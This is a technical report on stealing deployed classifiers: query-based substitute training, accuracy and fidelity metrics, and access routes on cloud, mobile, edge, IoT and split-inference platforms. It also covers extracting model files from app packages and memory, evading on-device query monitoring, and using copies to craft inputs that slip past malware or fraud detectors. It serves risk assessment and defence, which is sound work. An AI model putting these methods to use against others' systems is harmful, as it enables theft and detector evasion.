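# Model stealing against deployed classifiers: how attackers get their data and how to judge the risk

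## What model stealing is and how its success is measured

Model stealing means making a working copy of someone else's machine-learning model without permission. Much of the literature calls it model extraction. An attacker either collects the model's outputs for many inputs and trains a copy on them, or takes the model from the device that runs it. The original keeps working, so the owner may not notice. The owner loses confidentiality and anything that depended on nobody else having the model.

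This report covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A malware detector, for example, takes a program file and returns "benign" or "malware". Developers usually make a classifier by supervised learning. They gather example inputs (the training data), label each with its correct class, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the outputs fit the labels. The image classifier attacked in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) had 193 million parameters.

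Inputs are often cheaper to collect than to label. A crawler can collect a million photographs, but a person has to look at each one to label it, and for a medical scan that person has to be a doctor. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives the need for large datasets, expert knowledge and computing power as the main reasons why cloud services that rent out models exist. A trained classifier produces labels at almost no cost per item, which makes it attractive to anyone who has plenty of inputs and no labels.

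### The basic attack

The attacker uses the victim classifier in place of human labellers. The attacker gathers inputs, sends each one to the victim classifier as a query, stores the output with the input, and trains a substitute model on the resulting pairs. This training is ordinary supervised learning, except that the labels are the victim classifier's predictions, including its mistakes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) denotes the victim classifier by a function *f* and the substitute by *f̂*, which the attacker trains on pairs of an input *x* and an output *f(x)*. The number of queries measures the effort the attack takes, and the query budget is the upper limit on that number.

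The classifier usually returns either a hard label, which is only the predicted class, or a soft label, which is a probability for each class. A soft label gives the attacker more information per query.

Many attacks run in rounds, and *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes the usual pattern. The attacker trains a substitute model on a small seed set, generates new inputs from the old ones, queries the victim classifier once for each new input, and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. The attacker repeats this process until the budget runs out. Some attacks use the substitute model to choose the new inputs, because the attacker can compute its gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input) but not the victim classifier's. In the oldest version, each round doubles the set, so 100 seed inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

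Two papers from 2016 started the field in its present form. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained substitute models using hard labels alone, then used the substitutes to find inputs that the original models misclassified. Both teams attacked models they had set up in their own accounts.

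The loop needs only query access, which is normally all an outsider has to a classifier in the cloud. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical service, in which customers send inputs over an interface, usually pay per query, and never see the model's architecture or parameters. A mobile classifier ships inside a phone app, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews work in which researchers copied models out of app packages. An edge classifier runs on local hardware near the source of the data, such as a computer beside a production line. An IoT classifier runs on a small connected device such as a camera or sensor. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists stronger user privacy and real-time analysis among the reasons for running models there.

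### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

A substitute model copies a classifier's behaviour, which is a different aim from recovering its parameters. For many neural networks, nobody can recover the parameters exactly from queries because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, different parameters can produce identical outputs. One example is a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. If the weights and bias going into one unit are multiplied by a positive number *c*, and the weights leaving it are divided by *c*, the parameters change but every output stays the same. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. The most an attacker can get from inputs and outputs is therefore a network that agrees with the victim classifier on every possible input. Obtaining such a network is called functionally equivalent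 extraction. Attackers have managed this for simple models, in some cases by solving for the parameters from exact probabilities.

In the worst case, extracting a functionally equivalent copy takes an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3*k* that take on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries to extract, where *p* is the number of values an input feature can have. With 8-bit pixels and *k* = 10, this is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. But these networks output nonzero values only on a tiny part of the input space, and a trained classifier need not resemble them. The paper also proves that checking whether two networks with known weights agree everywhere is NP-hard, meaning computationally out of reach in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports the paper as showing that functionally equivalent extraction is itself NP-hard,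 which the theorem does not establish. Neither result gives an owner much reassurance, since a thief seldom needs agreement on every possible input.

### Distillation and theft

Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard engineering method, called knowledge distillation. A developer trains a large "teacher" network, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs with less computation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why soft labels suit this so well. Given a picture of a BMW, the teacher may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a much larger one than it assigns to "carrot". The hard label "car" omits these relative probabilities.

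Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a smaller network can learn from such ratios. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on the ordinary labels made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after they had adjusted one parameter to suit that test set.

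The method has one adjustable part. A network computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities *q* with the softmax function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, making very small probabilities large enough to influence training. The digit experiment used *T* = 20. An attacker who receives full probabilities can get the same effect by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues did this with *T* = 1.5.

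Distillation and model stealing overlap technically. Oliynyk and colleagues note that a distillation method can be used for stealing whenever the student needs only the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is complete. The difference is whether the teacher's owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those are language models, but the same distinction applies to classifiers.

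The law has not settled where that line falls. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, argues that in the United States distilling a rival's model "is not obviously illegal". Copyright does not cover machine-generated outputs, trade-secret law is hard to apply to answers that any customer can see, and the computer-crime statute requires unauthorised access, which a paying customer does not need. Contract terms are the most direct tool, but they bind only the customer who accepted them, not a third party who buys the outputs from that customer. At talks in July 2026, American officials warned that some collection of outputs could amount to theft, while Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

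### Why attackers want a copy

The most obvious reason for a competitor to steal a model is to avoid most of the cost of developing one. The owner has paid for data, labels, computing time and a lot of trial and error. Jagielski and colleagues note that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run.

An attacker may also want to stop paying for queries. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that 1,000 predictions on BigML cost between 10 cents and 5 dollars, depending on the subscription. One of their attacks on BigML used 4,013 queries to copy a decision tree, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. At those prices the copy would have cost between 40 cents and about 20 dollars, and every later prediction would have been free. A provider that charges little for training and hopes to earn the money back on queries could lose that income.

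Other attackers steal a model to prepare another attack on the same system, rather than to use its predictions. NIST says that extraction is often not an end goal. With a copy on their own machine, these attackers know all its parameters and can experiment without the owner noticing. They can look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the predicted class changes but a person sees nothing wrong. Spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners are the obvious targets. Attackers can also use the copy to infer whether a particular record was in the training data.

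### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

These motives call for different measures of success. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the substitute model and the victim classifier agree. For *N* test inputs with true classes *y*,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

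where the bracket counts 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if not. Readers of the older papers need some care with the words, since Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for what is now fidelity.

Suppose a classifier with two classes faces 1,000 test inputs, with these results:

| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim right** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
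| **Victim wrong** | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The victim classifier's accuracy is 90% and the substitute model's is 88%. They agree on 855 + 75 = 930 inputs, so fidelity is 93%. The 75 shared errors raise fidelity and do nothing for accuracy. (With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer. With more classes they can differ, and then they do not count as agreement.)

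A substitute model's accuracy and fidelity don't determine each other. If the victim classifier is 90% accurate and the substitute is 88% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 78% to 98%, depending on how far their errors overlap. With the same victim and a fidelity of 93%, the substitute's accuracy can be anywhere from 83% to 97%. A substitute that made no mistakes would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it would disagree with the victim on each of the victim's 100 mistakes.

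A competitor who wants a product to sell cares about the 880 files that the substitute model classifies correctly, while an attacker who wants to slip malware past a detector cares about the 930 on which the two models agree, and especially the 75 that both get wrong. The attacker already knows which files are malicious and can use the substitute to predict which of them the detector is likely to pass, without querying the detector again. If the two models made their errors independently, they would share only about 12, so 75 shared errors are strong evidence that the substitute has learned the victim classifier's own weaknesses.

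A fidelity score should not be judged against 100%, because even a copy trained on the victim's own training inputs can disagree with the victim. Jagielski and colleagues trained such copies of a clothing-image classifier. The copies agreed with the victim on about 93% of test images, whether or not the team reproduced the random choices made in training. The achievable agreement varies with the task, and the same paper reached 97.6% on pictures of house numbers. On random inputs, the clothing-image copies' agreement fell to between 59% and 66%, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) adds that a copy can have high fidelity on natural test data and still miss whole branches of a decision tree that those data never reach.

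Even on ordinary inputs, high average fidelity can hide disagreement about individuals. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, stole classifiers of US census records and then generated thousands of slight variants of each substitute model. On the income task, the high-fidelity variant that differed most from the reference model gave a different prediction for 8% to 10% of people. The paper also reports that at least one variant changed the prediction for 20% to 74% of people, but that figure is less informative because it can only grow as one samples more variants. The fidelity score therefore overstates how useful a stolen model is to a thief who plans to make decisions about particular people.

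Transferability, the third measure, concerns attackers who want to deceive the victim classifier. Take *M* adversarial examples *x′*, each of which changes the substitute model's prediction for an original input *x*. Transferability is the share that also changes the victim classifier's prediction:

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Papers differ in how they count successful adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues count how often the victim classifier misclassifies the altered inputs, which includes some mistakes it would have made anyway. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a substitute model that was 67% accurate, compared with roughly 95% for the victim. The victim still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute.

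More accurate substitute models probably do transfer better. In their digit experiments, which covered nine architectures, the more accurate substitutes generally transferred better, with a correlation of about 0.88. They conclude from a separate test on traffic signs that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated, but that test compared only three substitutes. A substitute far too inaccurate to sell can still be good enough for an attack, so an owner who worries about evasion has to measure transferability directly.

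## Finding out what an attacker can reach on cloud, mobile, edge and IoT platforms

A query attack works only if the attacker can send the classifier inputs and read its outputs. An owner should therefore find out what an attacker can reach before estimating how many queries a theft would take. Some deployed classifiers accept no input from outsiders, so an attack that needs 10,000 chosen queries is no threat to them, even if it works well in a laboratory. Others expose more than their outputs. If an app package contains the model as a readable file, for example, anyone can copy the model exactly, and the price of queries makes no difference.

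The owner can map access by following one input from where it arises to where the result takes effect. Each point on this path holds something worth taking, such as the raw input, the model's parameters, the values that pass between its layers, or the output. For each point, the owner notes who can reach it and what would prevent them. Ordinary customers belong on that list, because they may have the device at home, where they can do things to it that a stranger on the network could not.

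### Four routes to the model

In *SoK*, a survey of model theft from devices, Nayan and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of access they need: app-based, device-based, communication-based or model-based.

In the app-based route, the attacker downloads the app package from an app store or takes it from a device through a security flaw, then unpacks it and looks for the model file. Because packages are public, one person can search thousands of them, and researchers who did so found many unprotected models. Encrypting the file helps, but the app needs the key to run the model, and some developers have shipped the key in the same package. Even with a readable file, the attacker still has to work out from the app's code what input the model expects and what its outputs mean.

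The device-based route is to read the model from the device's memory. An app that stores its model encrypted must decrypt it before use, so a plaintext copy sits in memory while the classifier runs. An attacker who controls the device can make the app load the model and then search for it, provided they know how the software framework lays out models in memory. This takes manual work for every app. Some apps run the classifier only for users with a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank, and such checks hindered Nayan and colleagues when they tried this.

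Communication-based attacks collect data that move between parts of the device during a computation, for example between main memory and a graphics processor, or side-channel traces such as power use and electromagnetic emission. The name refers mostly to traffic inside the device and has little to do with the internet connection. Attackers often learn only the number and type of the model's layers from the traces, though some have recovered the weights too. Many of these attacks require the attacker to run software beside the victim classifier or share memory with it. The attacker must also store the recordings or send them out, which makes discovery more likely.

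The model-based route uses only queries and works in much the same way wherever the classifier runs. Because attacks designed for the cloud should also work on devices, the survey includes them.

Nayan and colleagues illustrate the routes with an Android health app. Its classifier diagnoses skin cancer, diabetes and memory loss from body sensor data, including heart and brain recordings. An attacker downloads and unpacks the app, but the developer has encrypted the model. The attacker then runs the app and searches the phone's memory, but the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software cannot read. Next, the attacker records the traffic between the protected part and the rest of the phone, but the developer has shuffled that traffic at random. Finally, the attacker sends queries, and the developer returns misleading answers to the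 suspicious ones.

In this story the attacker tries the routes in order because every defence works. A real attacker would start with the easiest route. The package and the memory can give them the model itself, with every parameter, while queries give them only a substitute model. Distorting the outputs therefore protects very little if the owner ships a readable model file.

### What each platform exposes

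Outsiders can't use most of these routes against a cloud classifier. To take the model file, an attacker would have to break into the provider's servers. Zhao and colleagues add that the provider can monitor queries, alter outputs and restrict access, though the wide availability that makes the service useful also gives attackers access to it.

On the other platforms, what an attacker can reach depends heavily on who holds the device. The table shows what is usually within reach on each one. Its last row covers a model that runs its first layers on a device and the rest in the cloud.

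| Platform | What an attacker can see | What limits the number of queries | What a query costs | Can the owner observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud** | Inputs and outputs only | Rate limits, account rules and the attacker's money | A fee, often a fraction of a cent | Yes, every query reaches the provider's servers |
| **Mobile app** | The app package; on a phone the attacker controls, also memory and outputs | The phone's speed, plus any login or counter in the app | Computing time and battery charge | Only if the app sends usage data back |
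| **Edge hardware** | For an administrator, potentially the model file, memory and outputs; for an outsider, at most the outputs | The machine's speed | Electricity | Yes if the owner runs the machine, otherwise only through usage data |
| **IoT device** | For someone holding it, stored software and physical traces; from a distance, only its behaviour | A slow processor, the battery and the need to feed real signals to a sensor | Energy and time | Rarely, though power use may rise |
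| **Split between device and cloud** | Final outputs, and intermediate values on the device or on the link | The cloud provider's limits | Usually the cloud fee | Yes, the cloud part takes part in every prediction |

Query fees are a weak barrier to model stealing. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running machine learning on small devices, lists Google's December 2021 price for tasks such as face detection as $1.50 per 1,000 requests. At that rate, 10,000 queries would cost $15 and a million would cost $1,500, which is little for a company that wants to avoid developing its own model. The provider's record of who sent the queries is probably a more serious obstacle.

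### Why local queries escape limits and monitoring

A provider can bill, limit and inspect cloud queries because they all arrive at servers it controls. Queries to a classifier on a device don't pass through those servers. Each device has its own copy of the model, which may be offline when someone uses it. An attacker can disconnect the device and query the classifier for a week without leaving a record outside the device. *TinyMLOps* also concludes that the high volume of requests might reveal an attack in the cloud, but the same attack on a device will probably go unnoticed.

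The developer can build a counter into the app, for instance by selling prepaid packages of predictions and blocking further predictions when a package runs out. But the counter then runs on the attacker's hardware, and according to the same paper, counting securely on an untrusted offline device is not trivial.

Monitoring can conflict with privacy. Some detectors of model stealing look for unusual patterns in the inputs, so the developer of an on-device classifier would have to collect those inputs. Developers often run the model on the device to keep those inputs there. A compromise is to collect only anonymous statistics, such as the number of predictions and the time each one took, whenever the device next connects. A report of 200,000 predictions from one phone would be a useful warning, but an attacker could stop the phone from sending it. *TinyMLOps* also describes running detectors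 on the device itself as feasible, although in 2022 no framework for small devices supported them.

When an attacker can query a model without going through a network, the hardware limits the query rate, and that limit can be high. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, ran a small radio classifier on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, an inexpensive computer for edge applications, and each prediction took 0.31 milliseconds. At that speed, a million predictions would take a little over five minutes. Their network had only three hidden layers of 100 units each, and a large image classifier would be much slower, but the device's owner should not count on its processor to keep the number of queries low.

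Nayan and colleagues are more optimistic about IoT devices. They argue that even an efficient attack of about 10,000 queries raises a device's power consumption noticeably, so defenders may detect the attack and cut it off. This helps when the defender can monitor the device's power. A factory that operates its own sensors could notice that one of them is draining its battery, but a manufacturer that has sold a camera to the attacker can't see how much power it uses, and the attacker has no reason to report the drain.

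### Three kinds of remoteness

Remoteness is how little of the model, its outputs and its operating conditions an attacker can reach. It helps to assess these three separately, because an attacker can have access to one but not another. Security discussions often treat remoteness as a single scale, with the cloud as most remote and a phone in the attacker's hand as least.

If an attacker cannot access the model file, they cannot copy it directly and must learn from the model's behaviour instead. Lack of file access does not prevent queries.

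The attacker may get only restricted outputs, such as hard labels or an action triggered by the prediction, like a gate opening. An attack may then take more queries.

The attacker may instead lack access to the conditions that produce the inputs. Few people can record a particular turbine's vibrations in the hours before it fails, whereas anyone can take photographs similar to those customers send to a photo classifier. An attacker without such access may be able to send any query but not know which queries resemble the real inputs, or may be unable to send any.

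Running a photo classifier in the cloud keeps its model file out of an attacker's reach, but the classifier may return full probabilities, and its operating conditions are publicly known. A competitor who buys a machine with a built-in fault detector may be able to copy the model file, and would then have a working copy without needing any vibration data. If the competitor can't reach the file and has to train a substitute model, the main difficulty is the lack of vibration data. Moving a classifier from a phone to the cloud changes only access to the file by itself, so the owner should still ask what the outputs reveal and whether outsiders can obtain realistic inputs.

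### Wireless IoT: learning without queries

An attacker targeting a radio device may be unable to query its classifier or see the classifier's inputs. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, simulated this situation with a small IoT transmitter that shares a channel with another transmitter. In each time slot, the device measures the power on the channel, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to predict whether the channel is idle or busy. If the prediction is "idle", the device sends its data, and the receiver returns a short acknowledgement (ACK) when the data arrive.

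The attacker cannot put a measurement into this classifier or read its prediction, but can measure the channel with a separate antenna and listen for ACKs. There is no need to decode them, because an ACK is short and always follows a data transmission. The attacker pairs each set of ten measurements with the presence or absence of an ACK and trains a classifier on the pairs. If *p* is the power in a slot *t*, and the superscripts T and A mark the transmitter's and the attacker's antennas, the two classifiers are

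$$f\big(p^{T}_{t-9},\dots,p^{T}_{t}\big)\in\{\text{idle},\ \text{busy}\} \qquad \hat f\big(p^{A}_{t-9},\dots,p^{A}_{t}\big)\in\{\text{ACK},\ \text{no ACK}\}$$

The attacker's inputs differ from the victim's because their antennas are in different places and pick up different noise. The labels differ too, because the attacker labels each slot by whether an ACK follows, while the victim classifier predicts whether the channel is idle. If the classifier mistakes a busy channel for an idle one, the device transmits, the signals collide, and usually no ACK follows. The attacker then gives that slot the same label as one in which the device stayed silent.

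In 500 test slots, the victim classifier mistook 2.68% of idle slots for busy and 1.03% of busy slots for idle, and the device achieved 96.43% of the throughput that a perfect classifier would have allowed. The attacker then trained a classifier on 1,000 observations and jammed the slots in which that classifier predicted a successful transmission. Throughput fell to 22.70%, and the share of attempted transmissions that succeeded fell from 95.58% to 23.12%. When the attacker instead transmitted during the short measuring phase, which made idle channels look busy, throughput fell to 8.04%.

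These figures measure damage, not how well the attacker copied the classifier. A jammer with no classifier could transmit continuously and would probably do just as much harm. Having a classifier lets the attacker transmit less and lowers the chance of discovery. The paper does not report how often the attacker's classifier agrees with the original, and it warns that the two may not be similar.

The longer paper by Sagduyu and colleagues describes a similar simulation in enough detail to estimate how often the attacker's classifier agreed with the victim classifier. The 500 test slots included 95 successful transmissions. The attacker's classifier missed 4 of these and wrongly predicted a success in 8 of the other 405 slots, so it was right about the ACK in 488 slots, or 97.6%. Predicting "no ACK" every time would have been right in 81%. The device transmitted 98 times and received 95 ACKs,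 so the ACKs differed from the victim classifier's decisions in only three slots. If both sets of figures describe the same 500 slots, as the matching counts of 95 suggest, the two classifiers agreed in between 97.0% and 98.2% of them. A jammer using the attacker's classifier would have transmitted in 99 slots, compared with 500 for one that jams continuously.

This is high fidelity for an attacker who never sent a query, probably because the two classifiers solve nearly the same problem. Both use the signal received from the other transmitter to detect whether it is active. The attacker mostly learned this task independently, using the ACKs as labels, rather than copying what the victim had learned.

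The positions in the simulations also favoured the attacker. Both papers place the attacker exactly as far from the other transmitter as the victim is, about 18 units in the IoT paper and 10 in the longer one. Average simulated signal strength depends on distance, so the attacker's measurements had the same average strength as the victim's. Neither result shows what happens to an attacker listening from a worse position.

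### How the attacker's position changes the result

In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) varied the attacker's position. The simulated victim is again a transmitter that listens for another signal before it sends. The attacker trains a substitute model on the signals that reach its own antenna and uses it to design a small disturbance that should make the victim's classifier mistake a real signal for noise. To isolate the effect of the inputs, the researchers assumed that the attacker's labels matched the victim's.

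They fixed the distance between the victim and the signal source at 1 and tried two sets of attacker positions. In the first set, the attacker stayed 0.5 from the source while its distance from the victim increased from 0.5 to 1.5. The substitute model was the same at all these positions, but the attacker needed more power to reach the victim from farther away. In the second set, the attacker stayed 0.5 from the victim while its distance from the source increased over the same range. The disturbance travelled equally far each time, but the substitute model had different training data. The best success rate the attacker could achieve fell as its distance from the source grew.

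Surprisingly, the attack worked better at a distance of 0.5 from the source than at 1, even though the attacker's training data matched the victim's distribution at 1 and not at 0.5. The signal was stronger at 0.5, and for this attack that mattered more than matching the victim's data. Adding hidden layers to the substitute model had a negligible effect on success.

The experiment at first favored the attacker by assuming that it knew the exact signal arriving at the victim when designing the disturbance. Success dropped when the attacker had to rely on the signal at its own antenna. Using a substitute model to choose how much power to use also worked worse than always using the maximum.

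The 2020 study does not refute the earlier simulations, because the attackers have different goals. The earlier attacker needs to know when the victim will transmit, and a rough measurement of power is enough for that. Kim and colleagues' attacker needs a disturbance that pushes the signal across the victim classifier's decision boundary, so the substitute must respond to small changes in the signal as the victim does. The study measured how often the deception succeeded, but not the substitute's fidelity. Part of the decline may also come from missed opportunities, because the attacker acts only when the substitute detects a signal, and detection gets harder with distance.

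The longer 2019 paper gives some idea of how much harder this gets. Sagduyu and colleagues moved the other transmitter from 10 to 20 units away from the victim and retrained the victim classifier. The share of busy slots it mistook for idle rose from 0.74% to 4.08%. An attacker at that distance would presumably lose a similar amount of accuracy. This would be a handicap, but a classifier with such error rates would still be good enough to time a jamming attack.

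Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, review this literature and treat imperfect training data as normal for a wireless attacker, who always collects data through their own channel. They also mention that an attack designed against a model that works on the signal over time does not necessarily deceive one that works on its frequencies.

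A device can also deliberately degrade the attacker's labels. In the longer 2019 paper, the transmitter sometimes did the opposite of what its classifier recommended, choosing slots in which the classifier was most confident, so the attacker learned from misleading ACKs. When it did this in 60% of slots, the higher of the attacker's two error rates rose from 4.21% to 69.44%, and throughput under attack recovered from 3.13% to 76.04%. But only 18.07% of the device's transmissions succeeded, and many of the failed ones would have disturbed other users of the channel. At 80% of slots, the device's own behaviour became so erratic that throughput fell to 56.25%.

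These results all come from simulations with a few transmitters, and reflections and movement in real radio channels would make the attacker's task harder. To judge the risk, an owner needs to know where someone could place a receiver and whether an outsider can observe the results of the device's actions. If an outsider can, the lack of a query interface is weak protection for a simple yes-or-no classifier like this one, though it protects better against an attacker who needs a precise substitute model.

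### Split inference

Some devices are too weak to run a whole neural network and too slow to connect for the owner to send every raw input to the cloud. Split inference divides the work. The device runs the first layers, sends their output to the cloud, and the cloud runs the remaining layers. If *f*<sub>e</sub> is the part on the edge device and *f*<sub>c</sub> the part in the cloud, the victim classifier is

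$$f(x) = f_c\big(f_e(x)\big)$$

The values *f*<sub>e</sub>(*x*) that travel between the device and the cloud are intermediate features, a partly processed version of the input that an ordinary query never reveals. This arrangement is easier to monitor than a classifier that runs entirely on the device, because the cloud takes part in every prediction and can count how many are made. However, it also gives an attacker the chance to intercept the features in transit.

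In *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with intercepted features from an image classifier. Their attacker does not know the model's design, its parameters or the layer at which the owner split it. The attacker receives the features as one long row of numbers, although inside the network they form a stack of small grids called channels.

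The attacker first recovers the shape of that stack. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have related values, and so do neighbouring points in the features. The attacker collects the rows for many images and computes how strongly each pair of positions varies together. The results form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, and the interval gives the width of the grids. The height follows from the proportions of the input image, and dividing the length of the row by width times height gives the number of channels. For example, if the row has 16,384 numbers and the width is 8, a square image implies a height of 8 and 256 channels. With 512 images, the method found the correct width in every case the team tested. With very few images, the pattern became noisy and the estimate less reliable.

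The attacker then trains a substitute model that has a matching division into two parts. Its training minimises

$$\alpha\,\big\lVert f_e(x)-\hat f_e(x)\big\rVert^2 + \beta\, L_{\text{out}}$$

where the first term makes the substitute's intermediate features resemble the intercepted ones, and *L*<sub>out</sub> measures how far its final prediction is from the victim classifier's output, or from the true class if the attacker cannot see the output. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between the two.

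The features made the substitute model much more useful for fooling the victim classifier. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The team designed adversarial examples on the substitute, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and tested them on the victim. The success rate was 61% when the substitute was trained on outputs alone and 96% when it was also trained on the features. Another attack, which combines the substitute with further queries to the victim, improved from 69% to 96%. On images of house numbers, the gain was smaller for one of the victims, from 62% to between 73% and 79%, depending on where the team divided the models.

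However, in the experiment that compared different weights for the features, giving them more weight improved the substitute's accuracy only marginally. Intercepted features are therefore much more useful to someone who wants to get an altered image past the classifier than to a competitor who wants a model to sell.

Training on the features made the adversarial examples less successful than training on outputs alone when the owner divided the victim classifier at a deep layer and the attacker divided the substitute at a very shallow one. In the experiments, the divisions that gave the most accurate substitutes also tended to give the most successful attacks, so an attacker can reduce this risk by training several substitutes with different divisions on the same intercepted data and keeping the most accurate.

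The main experiments assume that the attacker has 5,000 images from the same collection as the victim's training data and can match each image with its features. A stranger who records traffic without knowing which images produced it could not train a substitute this way. Rossolini and colleagues also assume that the attacker gets past any encryption on the link, for example by extracting the key from the device through a side channel.

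The other scenario requires no break-in. A company may offer both parts of the model as a service, which gives its customers legitimate access to the features. A customer can choose the images, record the features and use the substitute to attack other customers. Encrypting the connection prevents outsiders from reading the features, but it doesn't stop a customer who can read them before the device encrypts them.

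## Checking whether the model can be copied from the device

An assessor should look for a readable copy of the model before evaluating query attacks, because a thief who has the file needs no queries and pays nothing for data, labels or training.

The file also helps someone who wants to deceive the classifier. Mobile software frameworks often compile a model into a form that makes predictions but can't compute gradients, which many of the most effective adversarial attacks need. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 61 studies published between 2019 and 2025, describes a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 real-world compiled models back into a form that can compute gradients. Attacks that used the gradients succeeded in 89.03% of cases, compared with 10.23% for ordinary attacks from outside the model.

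Developers can protect the model to different degrees, and each degree keeps out a different attacker.

| Where the model is | Whom this stops | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain file in the app package** | Nobody who can unpack an app | An exact copy |
| **Encrypted file** | Anyone searching thousands of packages automatically | A key shipped with the app, and the decrypted copy in memory |
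| **Decrypted in ordinary memory** | Other apps on an unmodified phone | An exact copy, for anyone who controls the phone |
| **Partly in a trusted execution environment** | Someone who wants the complete model from memory | The exposed layers, the values that cross the boundary, physical traces and queries |
| **Wholly in a trusted execution environment** | Anyone who relies on software to read memory | Physical traces and queries |

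### Encrypting the file

An encrypted file looks like random bytes, which gives a simple test for encryption. If *p*<sub>*b*</sub> is the share of a file's bytes that have the value *b*, the file's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

and it reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, used this test in a survey of Android apps. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones came close to 8. The team set the threshold at 7.99, after excluding compressed files, which also score high. An owner can run the same test on a release package.

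Encryption adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption also prevents the easiest kind of theft, because a thief then has to work on each app separately. Nayan and colleagues suspect that many developers go without it because most ready-made protection is tied to one supplier's products. The few research tools focus on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, but only about 7% of the models the team collected were pure TensorFlow models.

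Some developers obfuscate the model instead, for example by removing readable layer names or converting the model into program code. Sun and colleagues don't count this as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it. Software can also reverse some obfuscation. The 2026 review describes a tool, REDLC, that reconstructed 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy.

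### How many apps leave the model readable

The earliest of the large app surveys is *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), by Xu and colleagues. They collected 16,500 popular apps from Google Play and found 166 that used deep learning in June 2018 and 211 in September. According to *SoK*, 39.2% of the models Xu's team extracted were obfuscated and 19.2% were encrypted. The encryption figure may be too high because, as Sun and colleagues point out, Xu's team counted as encrypted any file its software could not parse, which includes files with unusual formats.

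The number 16,500 appears in two of these surveys by coincidence. Xu and colleagues use it for the number of apps, while Nayan and colleagues extracted about 16,500 models from about 210,000 app packages. The figure of 211 in the older survey is also a count of apps, although *SoK* describes it as a count of models.

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 with models on the device, and 602 of those (41%) had no encryption. On Google Play only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, the Chinese store that supplied 1,131 of the 1,468. For a developer who publishes on Google Play, the relevant comparison is therefore the Google Play group, in which about three in four had no encryption. The Chinese apps often used models from commercial suppliers such as SenseTime, which sells face-recognition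 software and encrypts its files. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 (65%) were readable, although the paper gives the figure as 77%.

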